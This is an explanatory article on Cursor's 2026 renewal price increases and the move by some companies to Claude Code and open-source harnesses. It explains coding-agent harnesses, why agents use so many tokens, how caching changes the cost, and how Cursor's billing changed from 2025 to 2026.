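# Cursor's 2026 price increases and the move to Claude Code and open-source coding harnesses

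## What happened in July 2026, and who was involved?

Cursor is a program for writing software with AI, and many companies buy it for their programmers on yearly contracts. In July 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that some of these companies had received renewal quotes several times the previous year's price. Some were moving their spending to Claude Code, a rival product from the AI company Anthropic. Others were running open-source or home-built software with cheaper AI models, and claimed savings of 25% to 97%.

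The Information's report is paywalled, but The Next Web's *The AI coding fight just moved from the model to the harness* summarised it on 29 July. A day earlier, Laura Bratton, who writes The Information's Applied AI newsletter, discussed related findings on the site's video show, in the episode *Trump Admin Nears AI Rules Framework, Microsoft’s Mythos Alternative* (2026).

### Cursor, Claude Code and Codex

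Cursor's makers built it from VS Code, a code editor many programmers already knew, and kept much of its look and its extension system. They added AI that can navigate a project's code and, according to Contrary Research, built-in support for agents that work on the code with some independence.

Cursor resells some AI models made by other companies. Reece (2026), in *More on Cursor*, describes two ways customers could pay to use one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6. They could buy a Cursor subscription, and Cursor would pay OpenAI, or they could enter a key to their own OpenAI account and pay for exactly what the model read and wrote. When Reece wrote, at the end of August, Cursor subscriptions were about to stop covering OpenAI's models. Cursor also offers Composer, which it developed itself, and Grok, which comes from SpaceX's AI business. By July, SpaceX had agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion.

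Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which Anthropic tunes for its own models. OpenAI's equivalent, Codex, is the third main product in this market. A fourth, Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, had lost customers to Claude Code over the winter, as had Cursor.

Two of Cursor's suppliers are also its competitors, and Bratton attributed much of Cursor's loss of customers to this. A company that uses Anthropic's models through Cursor can buy the same models directly from Anthropic, in a tool Anthropic has optimised for them, and a price increase at Cursor is a good time to try it.

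Few companies switch completely, though. T-Mobile lets its engineers use all three products, and Bratton said she was hearing much the same from nearly every technology chief she spoke to. They wanted to be able to drop one supplier if it raised prices, or if a change in government policy cut off access to its models. So a company can move most of its spending from Cursor to Claude Code without cancelling anything, as its programmers use Claude Code more often.

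### From the programmer to the model and back

A small example helps explain a few terms needed to understand what happened in July. Suppose a programmer changes how an online shop calculates postage, and a test (a short piece of code that checks whether other code gives the right answer) now fails. She types "fix the failing postage test" into Cursor or Claude Code.

Her sentence does not go straight to a model. A language model takes in text and produces text; on its own it cannot open a file or run a test. The software around it does those things, and programmers call that software the *harness*. The harness gives the model context and tools and runs its steps. Simon Willison, a software developer, quotes Cursor's own list of the tools in its harness, which covers editing code, searching it by meaning or for an exact string, and running commands in a terminal. With those tools, the postage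 job might go like this:

1. The harness sends the model the programmer's sentence, along with standing instructions and a description of each tool. The model returns a command to run the test.
2. The harness runs the test, which fails, and sends the error message to the model. The model returns the name of a file to open.
3. The harness sends the contents of the file. The model returns a corrected line.
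4. The harness writes the new line into the file and reports that it has done so. The model returns the command to run the test again.
5. The test passes, and the harness passes on the result. The model returns two sentences explaining the fix, and the harness shows them to the programmer.

She may have to step in, since Cursor's safeguards require the user's approval before the AI changes code or runs a terminal command, according to Contrary Research. Otherwise the loop runs by itself. A model that works through a programming task over many steps like this is a *coding agent*. Willison defines an agent more briefly as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

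One typed sentence has produced five calls to the model. PYMNTS's *Token Shock Hits Silicon Valley’s Biggest Spenders* (2026) points out that a chatbot makes one call per question.

Usage is measured and charged in *tokens*, the short pieces of text that models read and write. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) puts a token at about three quarters of a word, so a 300-word error message is roughly 400 tokens. Both the text sent to the model and the text it produces count. In the postage example, the programmer typed five words, and nearly all the tokens came from the instructions, the tool descriptions, the error message and the file.

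The calls in the list vary in difficulty. Working out the corrected line may take a strong model, while almost any model could write the two-sentence explanation at the end. A *router* is software that assigns each request to a model, usually so that simple work goes to a cheaper one. Some companies combine a router with an open-source harness, and Cursor now offers its own router.

A *seat* is a licence for one user, priced per month or year. If the customer pays only for seats, its bill is the same whether a user makes five calls or five thousand, and the seller absorbs the difference in cost. *Usage-based billing* charges for tokens, either instead of the seat price or on top of it, so the customer bears the risk of heavy use. According to PYMNTS, finance departments could forecast the cost of annual licences, but now a badly written prompt or a burst of experiments can raise the bill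 without warning.

Cursor moved most of its customers to usage-based billing in the middle of 2025. Some of the companies Bratton spoke to were only beginning to feel the change a year later, when their contracts came up for renewal, which is why it made news in July 2026. Anthropic has made a similar change. McLaughlin and Holmes reported in *Anthropic Changes Pricing to Bill Firms Based on AI Use* that businesses with heavy users of its Claude products were likely to pay significantly more as a result. A company that left Cursor for Claude Code was therefore still billed by usage.

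### What people mean by a harness

People use the word "harness" loosely, which makes the July story harder to follow. Bratton compared the model to a brain and the harness to the arms and legs that put it to work. She and the show's host settled on calling the harness a layer between the model and the application on the programmer's screen. *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, an article on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, describes three rings, with the model at the centre, the harness that comes with the coding agent around it, and whatever the customer adds for its own projects on the outside.

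Osmani's *Agent Harness Engineering* gives the broadest definition of a harness. His definition includes the written instructions, the tools, the sandbox where code runs, the logic that hands work from one model to another, and the logs of what each step cost. His examples include Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Aider and Cline.

Under Osmani's definition, the most practical one here, a company that drops Claude Code for an open-source harness is switching from one harness to another. The new harness has public code and can usually work with models from many companies. Claude Code's harness is proprietary, and Anthropic built it around its own models. Bratton named Kilo Code, OpenCode and Cline among the open-source alternatives and said that they make it easy to switch between proprietary and open-source models. Only weeks or months earlier, companies had been telling her that they did not want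 open-source models for coding because they assumed the results would be worse.

The second difference makes it harder to attribute savings to a new harness. A firm that changes its harness often changes its models on the same day, so if its bill then falls, the total doesn't show whether the new harness wastes fewer tokens or the new models are cheaper. Ilan Zerbib of Sapiom, a startup that has adopted OpenCode, may be right that "It's not about the model anymore", as he told The Information, but a lower bill would not prove it.

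### Who told The Information what

Two articles from The Information were in circulation that week, and they give somewhat different pictures. The renewal report, as summarised by The Next Web, is about customers who are angry with Cursor and others who are also working around Claude Code. Bratton's article, *Anthropic's Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models*, is about the many customers who stay with Claude Code even as it gets more expensive. It dates the mass movement to Claude Code to between the end of 2025 and early 2026, so July's renewal complaints came late in that migration.

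Two named customers, the drug company Sanofi and the security vendor Druva, were quoted renewal prices about five times the previous year's. "I may not renew with Cursor," said Sanofi's chief digital officer, Emmanuel Frenehard, adding that Claude Code gave him a better deal. A buyer would also say this during a negotiation, and "may not" leaves open the possibility of staying. Forward Future (2026), a newsletter that summarised Bratton's article, lists Druva with Workato, Automation Anywhere and Rubrik as companies whose developers still favour Claude Code, even as the companies introduce spending caps and routers.

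Separately, before July, a Priceline employee told Rebecca Bellan of TechCrunch that a routine Cursor renewal had come back at four to five times the old price. The newsletter StrictlyVC carried the story. In total, two newsrooms reported multiples in that range at three identifiable companies, which makes the increases the best-supported part of the account. The reports don't show how common such quotes were, because a customer whose renewal rose by 10% has little reason to call a reporter.

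The dollar amounts are less well supported. In The Next Web's summary, the only customer whose Cursor contract is described with dollar figures is an IT consulting firm that The Information did not name. The most dramatic figure for spending on Anthropic comes from the same firm, and outsiders can't check either number with it. The firm also negotiated Cursor down to a small fraction of its first quote, so the prices Cursor quoted may differ greatly from what customers paid.

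The savings figures come from people with something at stake, though to varying degrees. Codestrap, a coding consultancy, reported the 97% saving and credits it to a platform it built. Its customers, whose bills supposedly fell, are not named. Anthropic is an investor in Sapiom, which if anything gives Zerbib a reason to keep quiet about preferring a harness other than Anthropic's. His 25% figure is a saving that Sapiom expected but had not yet achieved.

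Most of the statistics in the July coverage come from Weave, a startup that sells model routing. Its data has an advantage over the anecdotes because it covers around 200 companies that use Claude Code and tracks cost and usage together. But it also has an obvious slant, because Weave benefits when companies worry about their AI bills and the data comes from its own customers, about half of them startups. A large drug company may behave quite differently.

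There is even less evidence on Codex. T-Mobile and the database company Neo4j told Bratton that their engineers were getting excited about it, and Neo4j felt it was getting a better return from Codex than from Claude Code. Bratton said neither company had given her data to support this. The Next Web's summary includes no comment from Cursor, but an unnamed source told Bratton that Cursor's revenue from large companies was still growing fast.

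## Why do coding agents run up large bills when the price of a token is falling?

A company's bill for AI models is the number of tokens its programmers use multiplied by the price per token. Prices have fallen, but coding agents use so many more tokens than older tools that bills have gone up. Most of the extra tokens are text the model has already read, because the harness sends it the whole conversation again at each step.

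### How a short job becomes millions of tokens

A language model retains nothing between calls, so the harness sends the full context every time, as *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes. In the postage example, the fifth call therefore repeated everything sent and received in the first four and added only the result of the second test.

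Let *c* be the starting context in tokens, meaning the instructions, the tool descriptions and the task itself. Let *g* be the text that each step adds, such as the contents of a file and the model's reply. The first call sends *c* tokens, the second sends *c* + *g*, the third *c* + 2*g*, and so on. Over *n* steps, the total input is:

*n·c* + *g·n*(*n* − 1)/2

The first part is the starting context, which the harness sends *n* times. The second part is the text added at each step. The harness sends step 1's text *n* − 1 times, step 2's text *n* − 2 times, and so on down to the last step's text, which it never sends.

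Suppose a job starts with 20,000 tokens, each step adds 3,000, and the agent takes 50 steps. These numbers are invented but not extravagant. Park and colleagues counted almost 13,000 tokens in Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions alone. The starting context contributes 50 × 20,000 = 1 million tokens, and the additions contribute 3,000 × 50 × 49 / 2 = 3.675 million, for a total of about 4.7 million tokens of input. The last call, which is the longest, contains only 167,000 tokens, so the model has received each of them 28 times on average.

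The cost of a job rises faster than the number of steps, because the formula contains *n* squared. A 100-step job would send 16.9 million tokens, 3.6 times as many as the 50-step job. The number of steps is also hard to control. In *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026), an agent took anywhere from 7 to 18 steps on the same task with the same settings. With the starting context and additions assumed here, 18 steps would send four times as many input tokens as 7.

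### What caching changes

At $3 per million tokens, the input for the 50-step job would cost about $14. Customers of the large providers seldom pay that much, because these providers can cache text they have already processed and charge far less when the model rereads it. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists Claude Sonnet 4 input at $3 per million tokens, or $0.30 per million if cached.

With caching, the customer pays the full price for each piece of text only once. The 167,000 new tokens cost $0.50 and the 4.5 million reread tokens cost $1.35, for a total of about $1.85.

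| Steps | Tokens in the last call | Total input tokens | Input cost without caching | Input cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47,000 | 0.3 million | $1.01 | $0.23 |
| 25 | 92,000 | 1.4 million | $4.20 | $0.67 |
| 50 | 167,000 | 4.7 million | $14.03 | $1.85 |
| 100 | 317,000 | 16.9 million | $50.55 | $5.91 |

These costs leave out the model's output and the charge for writing text to the cache. Anthropic adds 25% to the input price for text it stores for five minutes, which comes to about 13 cents over the 50 steps. Output costs $15 per million tokens on the same model, so 500 tokens of output per step would add 38 cents.

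Caching makes long jobs cheaper, but their cost still grows faster than the number of steps. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026), which derives much the same formula for its own agents, shows that caching cuts the squared term to a tenth of its size but increases the term proportional to the number of steps. In the table, 100 steps with caching still cost more than three times as much as 50. Caching also doesn't change the number of tokens used, as *FlowPlan* (2026) notes, so a finance department can learn little about cost from a report that an agent "used five million tokens" until it knows how many of them came from the cache.

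Coding agents at real companies can read almost all of their input from cache. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), a case study that includes Claude Code, counted 15.31 billion input tokens, about 480,000 per request. Cache reads made up 99.3% of these tokens, and caching cut the cost by 88.6%, close to the 87% saving in the 50-step example.

The discount is easy to lose, though. Anthropic's cheaper caching option keeps text for five minutes, so a programmer who takes a longer break may come back to an empty cache. Switching models has the same effect, because the new model has to process the whole conversation from the beginning, as *TurnCost* (2026) points out. At the end of the 50-step job, a call that costs about 5 cents with the cache would cost 50 cents without it.

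Cache prices now differ enough to make standard input and output prices a misleading guide to cost. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. For cached input tokens, Anthropic charges $0.25 per million on Fable 5.1, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists $1. The input for the 50-step job would cost about $2.80 on Fable 5.1 and $6.18 on Astra if both models took the same steps and split the text into the same number of tokens. In practice they wouldn't, so a company has to measure the cost on its own work.

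### What the April 2026 study measured

The most detailed public measurements come from Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*. They tested eight models, including three versions of Claude Sonnet, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and the open-weight Kimi-K2, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each task is a real problem from a public software project, with tests that check whether a fix works. All eight ran in OpenHands, an open-source harness that carried the full conversation forward unchanged, and each model attempted each task four times, for a total of 16,000 runs.

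The average task took 4.17 million tokens and cost $1.857. This is close to the worked example's $1.85 partly by luck, since the study's average mixes models with different prices and includes their output. Still, it confirms that one fairly small programming job can realistically use a few million tokens and cost a couple of dollars.

Bai and colleagues also measured ordinary chats about code, which averaged 3,390 tokens and $0.023. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens but cost only about 80 times as much, mainly because so much of what they processed was cheap, repeated input. Press coverage tends to repeat the larger ratio. For example, Tom's Hardware's *AI costs begin to bite as agents may increase token demand* says that agents can use more than 1,000 times the tokens of a chatbot. A company replacing chat with agents should expect its cost per task to rise by something closer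 to the smaller ratio.

For one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers broke down the cost by type of token. Cache reads were the largest cost in every phase, from setup to final checks, even though an output token costs far more than a cached one. Costs jumped when the agent opened a new file, ran tests or wrote a long summary. Resending a steadily growing conversation makes input grow quadratically, as in the formula above, so the paper overstates the growth by calling it "exponential". Park and colleagues often found that cost also grew quadratically with the number of tool calls.

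When the same model attempted the same problem four times, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off, while agents in the costlier runs more often reopened and re-edited the same files. Some of this spending is avoidable. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed 41–46% of a model's reasoning during its runs with little effect on the results.

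Experts' ratings of task difficulty only weakly predicted token use. About 7% of the tasks that experts expected to take a programmer less than 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. When Bai and colleagues asked the models to estimate their own token use in advance, the estimates were consistently too low, and their correlation with actual use never exceeded 0.39.

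Token use depended heavily on the model. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. The models ranked in much the same order on the 230 tasks that all of them solved, so harder problems don't explain the difference. On the 100 tasks that none of them solved, GPT-5 used less than half a million more tokens than on the solved ones, while Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more. A model with a low price per token can therefore lose much of its price advantage by using more tokens, especially if it keeps working on a problem it can't solve.

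These rankings are out of date because newer models have replaced most of the eight. The tasks are also shorter than much real work. Park and colleagues found that sessions in two public collections from Claude Code and Codex users averaged 84 and 87 steps, while their own SWE-bench Verified runs averaged between 8 and 63, depending on the model. Rereading cached text made up as much as 73% of the cost in the real sessions. The study's $1.857 is reasonable for fixing one bug, but probably too low for an afternoon of working continuously with an agent.

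### Which prices are falling

People who say that AI is getting cheaper often mean that the price of a fixed level of ability is falling. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the price of reaching a given score had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the test. List prices have also fallen. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI cut the input price of GPT-5.6 Luna, then its cheapest model, from $1 to $0.20 per million tokens, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. Anthropic still lists Claude Opus 4 at $15 per million input tokens but charges $4 for the newer Opus 5.5.

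A company gets the full benefit of these price cuts only if it is satisfied with models as capable as those it used last year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running frontier-level models had risen by about 3 to 18 times a year, even as prices per token generally fell, because the newer models were larger and reasoned at greater length. In November 2026, Cursor reported that Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 scored 37.5% on Cursor's own benchmark at an average cost of $0.31 per task, while Fable 5.2 scored 56.5% at $10.51 per task. Fable therefore cost about 34 times as much for a score about 1.5 times as high.

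The same work can also cost more when the price per token hasn't changed. A new model's tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, may divide the same text into more tokens. Claude Opus 4.7 had the same price per token as Opus 4.6, but the engineering-analytics company Jellyfish found that the same workload cost 40% more on it. In customers' actual weekly use, the increase was smaller, about 15% for heavy users and 21% for light ones.

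### What companies and their programmers spend

Jellyfish sells software for tracking engineering teams' work and managing AI token costs, so it has spending data from many companies but also benefits when executives worry about those costs. According to its report on the first half of 2026, the median user at a typical company cost about $5 a month in August 2025 and $81 in May 2026, a 16-fold rise, though $81 is still small beside a programmer's salary. The starting figure was so low that much of the rise may come from people who had barely used agents before.

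The very large bills come from a few heavy users. In May 2026, more than half of the users in Jellyfish's data cost less than $100 a month, but the mean was $248, and the top 1% cost at least $2,452 each. The most expensive user sometimes cost more than $12,500 a month, which Jellyfish gives as the salary of a junior developer in the US.

Cache reads made up 96% of all tokens in Jellyfish's data, which is consistent with agents repeatedly processing the same context, while the models' output made up 0.4%. Cache reads and writes together accounted for about 83% of the bill, and output for 16%. Cache reads cover any text the model has already processed, including the agent's earlier conversation, although Jellyfish describes them as the tool loading a company's code before each edit.

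Cursor's *Developer Habits Report*, published in spring 2026, similarly found that spending among its users was concentrated in a small group. *CFOs and the new economics of AI*, a post by Topoleski on Cursor's website, says that spending and token use were more unequal among Cursor's users than income is in any country. More recent data in Hollick's *The asymmetry of token consumption* show that the top 10% of users consumed nearly two-thirds of all tokens over four weeks. Many of them run several agents at once. Among the most engaged users, 86.6% had started a new agent while another was working, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the 90th percentile.

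The Developer Habits Report also found that the average cost of a request to an agent varied nearly ninefold between model families. Topoleski concludes that customers should have access to several models, which is what Cursor sells. Programmers may give their hardest requests to the most expensive models, which could explain part of the gap. The gap shrank to about sevenfold when measured per line of code that programmers accepted. Cursor told The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* that the comparison leaves out Google's Gemini models because few Cursor customers used them.

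Whether the heavy spending pays off is less clear. Jellyfish found that, across 324 companies, programmers who used more tokens in Cursor completed more code changes, but beyond a certain point extra tokens brought almost no further increase. Uber's chief technology officer said the company had used up its 2026 AI budget in a few months. Its operations chief, Andrew Macdonald, accepted that Uber was producing more code but found it hard to connect this with useful new features for customers, according to Tom's Hardware.

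All this makes a fixed price per seat risky for the seller. A price that covers the heaviest users would put off everyone else, and nobody can tell in advance what a job will cost. Jiaxin Pei, a co-author of the April study, told Smith (2026) in *How are AI agents spending your tokens?*, "You can't really price the agent well unless you can figure out the cost." Pei and his co-authors expect charging by consumption, which Cursor had already adopted for most customers, to remain the most practical option until someone can predict costs reliably.

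## How did Cursor change its prices, and why did some renewal quotes rise fivefold?

Until mid-2025, Cursor charged companies per message, regardless of how much work each message triggered. Over the next year, it moved them to per-token pricing. Customers on annual contracts kept most of their old terms until renewal, so a mid-2026 quote could reflect both the new pricing and a year's growth in agent use. Together, these changes can raise a quote fivefold even if the price per token stays the same. They explain less well the one case with public dollar figures, in which Cursor cut its opening quote by 83% after the customer objected.

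| Start date | Customers | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 16 June 2025 | Individuals on the Pro plan | From 500 requests a month to $20 of usage at list price |
| First renewal after 15 September 2025 | Companies on the Teams plan | From 500 requests per user to $20 of usage per user |
| 16 March 2026 | Team and Enterprise accounts still paying by the request | Frontier models start counting tokens |
| First renewal from 1 July 2026 | Companies on the Teams plan | From one pool of included usage to two, with an optional $120 seat |

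### The price of a message

Cursor's older plans gave each user 500 requests a month. A request was one message to a model and the model's reply. Colleagues could not share their allowances, and anyone who ran out could pay for more or wait in a slower queue at no extra cost, according to Cursor's *Plans & Usage*. Extra requests cost a fixed 4 cents each, according to Cursor's *Pricing Megathread and Q&A*.

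Requests to some models counted double, but the length of the text made no difference. In an example from Cursor's August 2025 documentation, a programmer asks Claude Sonnet 4 to plan a change and then to carry it out. The plan counts as one request, and the second step counts as two because the model is in its "thinking" mode. Cursor also offered Max Mode, an optional setting that counted tokens at the model maker's price plus 20%. In the documentation's Max Mode example, a conversation with the same two instructions uses 7.86 requests instead of three.

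Charging per message works badly for agents. The 50-step job in the previous section would cost about $2.36 on Claude Sonnet 4 at list price, including output and cache writes. If the programmer started it with one message, Cursor counted that as at most two requests, worth 8 cents. A job this long may have needed several messages, because according to Cursor's *Clarifying June 16 Pro Changes*, the Pro plan limited tool calls per request until June 2025. But even five messages would have been worth at most 40 cents.

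### Individual customers came first

Cursor first changed its $20-a-month Pro plan for individuals. From 16 June 2025, subscribers got $20 of model usage a month at list price instead of 500 requests. They also got unlimited use of Auto, a setting in which Cursor chooses the model.

Cursor explained this badly. It described the allowance as a "rate limit" and didn't make clear that "unlimited usage" applied only to Auto. In *Cursor*, Willison suspected that many subscribers had expected to lose access at the limit and instead ran up a substantial bill. On 4 July Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, apologised and offered refunds for unexpected charges since the change. Cursor said existing subscribers could also opt out and keep paying per request.

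According to the apology, *Clarifying our pricing* (Truell, 2025), $20 covered about 225 requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at median token use. The old plan had covered 250, because each Sonnet request counted as two. A typical Sonnet request therefore cost about 9 cents at list price, close to the 8 cents implied by the old plan.

In mid-2025, Cursor's price per message was about right for a typical request but much too low for the hardest requests, which Truell said cost about ten times as much as simple ones. Willison guessed that Cursor had been losing money on its savvier users, who packed a lot of text into each request. As agents took on longer jobs, ordinary users began to cost Cursor as much, even without deliberately packing their requests.

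### Companies had up to a year's grace

In August 2025 Cursor announced the same change for Teams, the plan that companies can buy without going through sales. Previously, each user had 250 Sonnet requests a month, and the customer paid 8 cents for each additional request (Truell, 2025, *Updates to Teams pricing*). The new terms gave each user $20 of usage, charged at list price plus a small fee per token, and let the customer buy more.

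The old allowance of 250 requests at 8 cents each was also worth $20, so its face value did not change. But at list price, $20 now pays for only eight of the 50-step jobs, while the old allowance would have paid for 50 of them even if each had taken five messages.

Truell argued that a fixed price per request overcharged for quick questions and undercharged for large tasks. He was right, but companies were moving to large tasks, so many could expect to pay more. A seat cost $40, according to Cursor's *Team Pricing*, but included only $20 of model usage. A customer in the forum discussion *Update to Teams and Auto Pricing* complained about this and asked for a $40 credit.

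The new terms applied from a customer's first renewal after 15 September 2025. A company that had bought an annual subscription in June 2025, for example, would not see the change until June 2026 (Truell, 2025, *Updates to Teams and Auto*). One customer with more than 300 seats asked on the forum whether it could switch from monthly to annual billing before the deadline and keep the price of $40 for 500 requests for another year. According to another reply in the discussion, annual subscriptions begun before 15 September would keep their terms until renewal.

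The delay made the eventual increase larger. In *The token bill comes due*, Bellan (2026) attributes much of the growth in token use to the models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released in November 2025, which made agents considerably better. A company that renewed in October 2025 moved to the new billing before most of that growth, while one that renewed in May or June 2026 faced both at once. Jellyfish's head of research told Bellan that token use per developer had risen about 18.6-fold in nine months.

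### The best models move to Max Mode

From 16 March 2026, Team and Enterprise accounts that still paid per request could use frontier models only in Max Mode, even if they had an annual contract. The change covered GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and the 4.5 and 4.6 versions of Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet.

In Cursor's *[Megathread] Frontier Models Moving to Max Mode for Legacy Team/Enterprise Plans*, the company said subscription prices would stay the same until the end of each billing period. But each message to these models now drew on the allowance according to the number of tokens it used. Cursor gave the same reason as in 2025, that newer models ran for longer and the cost of a request varied too much for a fixed price.

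In the same discussion, one customer reported going from one or two requests per prompt to 200 requests in two prompts. Another saw the count rise from two requests to more than 50, and said their company had used up its limits in an afternoon. Cursor had emailed administrators about the change the week before, but some programmers learned of it only when their allowance ran out.

List prices probably explain why small prompts with 300,000 tokens of context were using 30 to 50 requests, which one customer suspected was a bug. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $3 per million input tokens at the time and Opus 4.6 cost $5, so 300,000 tokens cost $0.90 to $1.50, or $1.08 to $1.80 with the 20% markup. If a request was still worth 4 cents, that is 27 to 45 requests. Customers were probably seeing these costs for the first time.

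Customers who still had request-based billing would move to usage-based billing at their next renewal, according to Cursor's *Request-Based Pricing (Legacy)*.

### Two pools and a $120 seat

In June 2026 Cursor changed the Teams plan again. The change applied immediately to new customers, and to existing ones at their first renewal on or after 1 July. Each seat now had two separate pools of included usage, according to Cursor's *Improvements to Teams Pricing*. One covered Auto and Cursor's own models, mainly Composer, and the other covered models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

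The Standard seat stayed at $40 a month, or $32 on an annual plan. A new Premium seat cost $120, or $96 on an annual plan, and included five times the Standard seat's usage for three times the price. Cursor aimed it at the few people who ran agents all day, and expected its Composer pool to last 99% of users for a full month of heavy work. According to a later version of Cursor's *Team Pricing*, new teams can no longer buy either seat.

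Tech Dev Notes (2026), a site that archives software companies' documentation, has a copy of the detailed rules from late June. When programmers used up the third-party pool, Cursor switched them to Composer and Auto. If they went back to a third-party model, their company paid extra based on usage. Cursor turned these charges on by default, so administrators who wanted a spending limit had to set one.

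Cursor did not publish the size of either pool. In *How much third-party API allowance does the Team plan include?*, a thread on Cursor's forum, an employee said the company gave no dollar amount for Teams, although it did for individual plans. A customer replied that he had known he was getting $20 under the previous plan, and that five times an unknown amount was still unknown. He added that Cursor could shrink the pools from one month to the next without his being able to tell.

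The employee answered that the dashboard showed how much each user had left, and later accepted that this made plans harder to compare before buying. A customer with a five-person team tried to estimate the size of the Teams pool from usage. On Teams, 17 million tokens had used 10% of one user's Composer pool, while on an individual $20 plan 340 million tokens had used less than half. If the token counts were comparable, the Teams pool was less than a quarter of the size. Cursor reasonably replied that token totals are not always directly comparable, and offered to look into the case. The team decided to go back to individual plans.

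### What Cursor asked for at renewal

These list prices apply to Teams. Large companies usually negotiate an Enterprise contract, which has no published price and lets all of a company's users share one pool of usage. According to *Migrating From Cursor Teams to Enterprise*, a post on the developer site daily.dev, the two sides can negotiate up to five terms: the annual commitment, the number of seats, the rate for extra usage, the shared credits and the markup on model prices. A large customer's renewal quote can therefore rise several times over even if the list price of a seat stays the same.

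The IT consulting firm in The Next Web's summary had 800 licences and paid about $200,000 in the year to May 2026. Cursor then asked for roughly $1.5 million "for the same usage", and the firm negotiated the price down to $250,000.

| | Price per year | Price per licence per month |
|---|---|---|
| Contract to May 2026 | about $200,000 | about $21 |
| Cursor's opening quote | about $1.5 million | about $156 |
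| Agreed renewal | $250,000 | about $26 |

The consultancy's old price was low. A Standard seat on an annual Teams plan cost $32, 50% more than the consultancy was paying. Hex, a data analytics startup and a smaller customer, paid roughly $40,000 a year for 70 employees, or about $48 each per month, Au Yeung (2025) reported in The Wall Street Journal. Even after the increase, the consultancy pays less per licence than the Teams list price.

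The opening quote was a high but not absurd estimate of what 800 programmers might use. Users in Jellyfish's data cost an average of $248 a month in May 2026. A finance company told The Pragmatic Engineer that it had planned to cap spending on tools such as Cursor at about $100 per user, and that people were reaching the cap in three to five working days. But Cursor would soon offer anyone an annual Premium seat for $96 a month. At that price, 800 seats would cost about $920,000 a year, though heavy use of Claude or GPT models would cost extra.

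The discount is hard to explain. If the firm really was using $1.5 million worth of models, and most of that money went to Anthropic and OpenAI, Cursor would lose around a million dollars a year by renewing at $250,000. A company might do that to keep an important customer, but it would be a large loss to accept for a firm that had paid $200,000.

Cursor may have opened with a price far above what it needed, expecting to come down. Or the $250,000 may buy much less than the original quote did, with a smaller commitment and more of the usage billed as extra. The consultancy expects to pay Anthropic at least $10 million this year, after almost nothing in 2025, so its programmers may now need much less from Cursor. The Next Web does not say what the final contract includes, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right. Either way, Cursor was willing to accept less than $1.5 million for the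 firm's business.

The consultancy was quoted 7.5 times its old price but ended up paying 25% more. The other cases also rest on quotes, so the final prices may have been lower. The Next Web gives neither the dollar amounts behind Sanofi's and Druva's fivefold quotes nor the prices they eventually agreed to. The Priceline renewal that Bellan reported, at four to five times the old price, could have been a first offer.

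### How much of the increase comes from heavier use

The published Teams rules make it possible to check whether heavier use could explain a fivefold rise. Suppose a company paid $40 a month per user in mid-2025 and bought nothing extra. Under the terms that applied from September 2025, and leaving out the surcharge, a user who consumes *u* dollars of models a month at list price, where *u* is more than 20, costs the company:

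40 + (*u* − 20)

The bill reaches $200, five times the old one, when *u* is $180. It would be $268, or 6.7 times the old bill, with Jellyfish's mean of $248, and $101, or about 2.5 times, with its median of $81. A company could therefore see a fivefold increase if its programmers used agents about as much as the average in Jellyfish's data, though that average depends heavily on a few people. Sanofi and Druva negotiate their own terms, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows that a bill could rise fivefold without Cursor raising any price.

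Costs also surged for Anthropic's customers, according to The Information, and Weave's data showed Cursor bills rising less than Claude Code bills over the six months before July. GitHub moved every Copilot plan to usage-based billing on 1 June 2026 (*AI Weekly*, 2026). Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers* describes OpenAI and Google moving in a similar direction. J.R. Storment, who runs an industry group for managing technology costs, told Bellan that by April some companies had already spent three times their token budget for all of 2026.

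This explanation may still hold for the consultancy despite the phrase "for the same usage", which could refer to the usage the firm had reached by May 2026 rather than its usage when it signed. While Cursor charged by the message, an agent could do far more work per message without adding to the bill, and the renewal quote may have been the first to charge for that extra work.

### Losses, suppliers and tied-in customers

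Cursor also had a reason to stop selling so cheaply. The Information reported that its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, was minus 23% in the quarter ending in January 2026. That means Cursor spent $1.23 on those costs for every dollar of revenue. The true gap may have been wider because, according to the same article, Cursor counts some of its model costs as marketing.

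Willison had suggested in July 2025 that investor subsidies for tokens might be ending. Christina Inge told LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, that AI coding companies were doing what Uber and DoorDash had done earlier, setting an unsustainably low price to attract users and then raising it once people relied on the product. The consultancy's $21 per licence looks like that kind of introductory price.

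But ending the subsidy explains only a small part of a fivefold quote. With costs unchanged, Cursor could have closed the 23% gap between its revenue and costs by raising prices 23% on average. Most of the losses also came from other customers. Newcomer, a newsletter about startups, reported that Cursor lost the most on a group of very heavy individual users, and that Enterprise contracts had far better margins. By April 2026 Cursor was making a gross profit on large companies and still losing money on individuals, according to the research firm Sacra. These are averages, so an old contract that charged by the message could still have been losing a lot of money even though large companies were profitable as a group.

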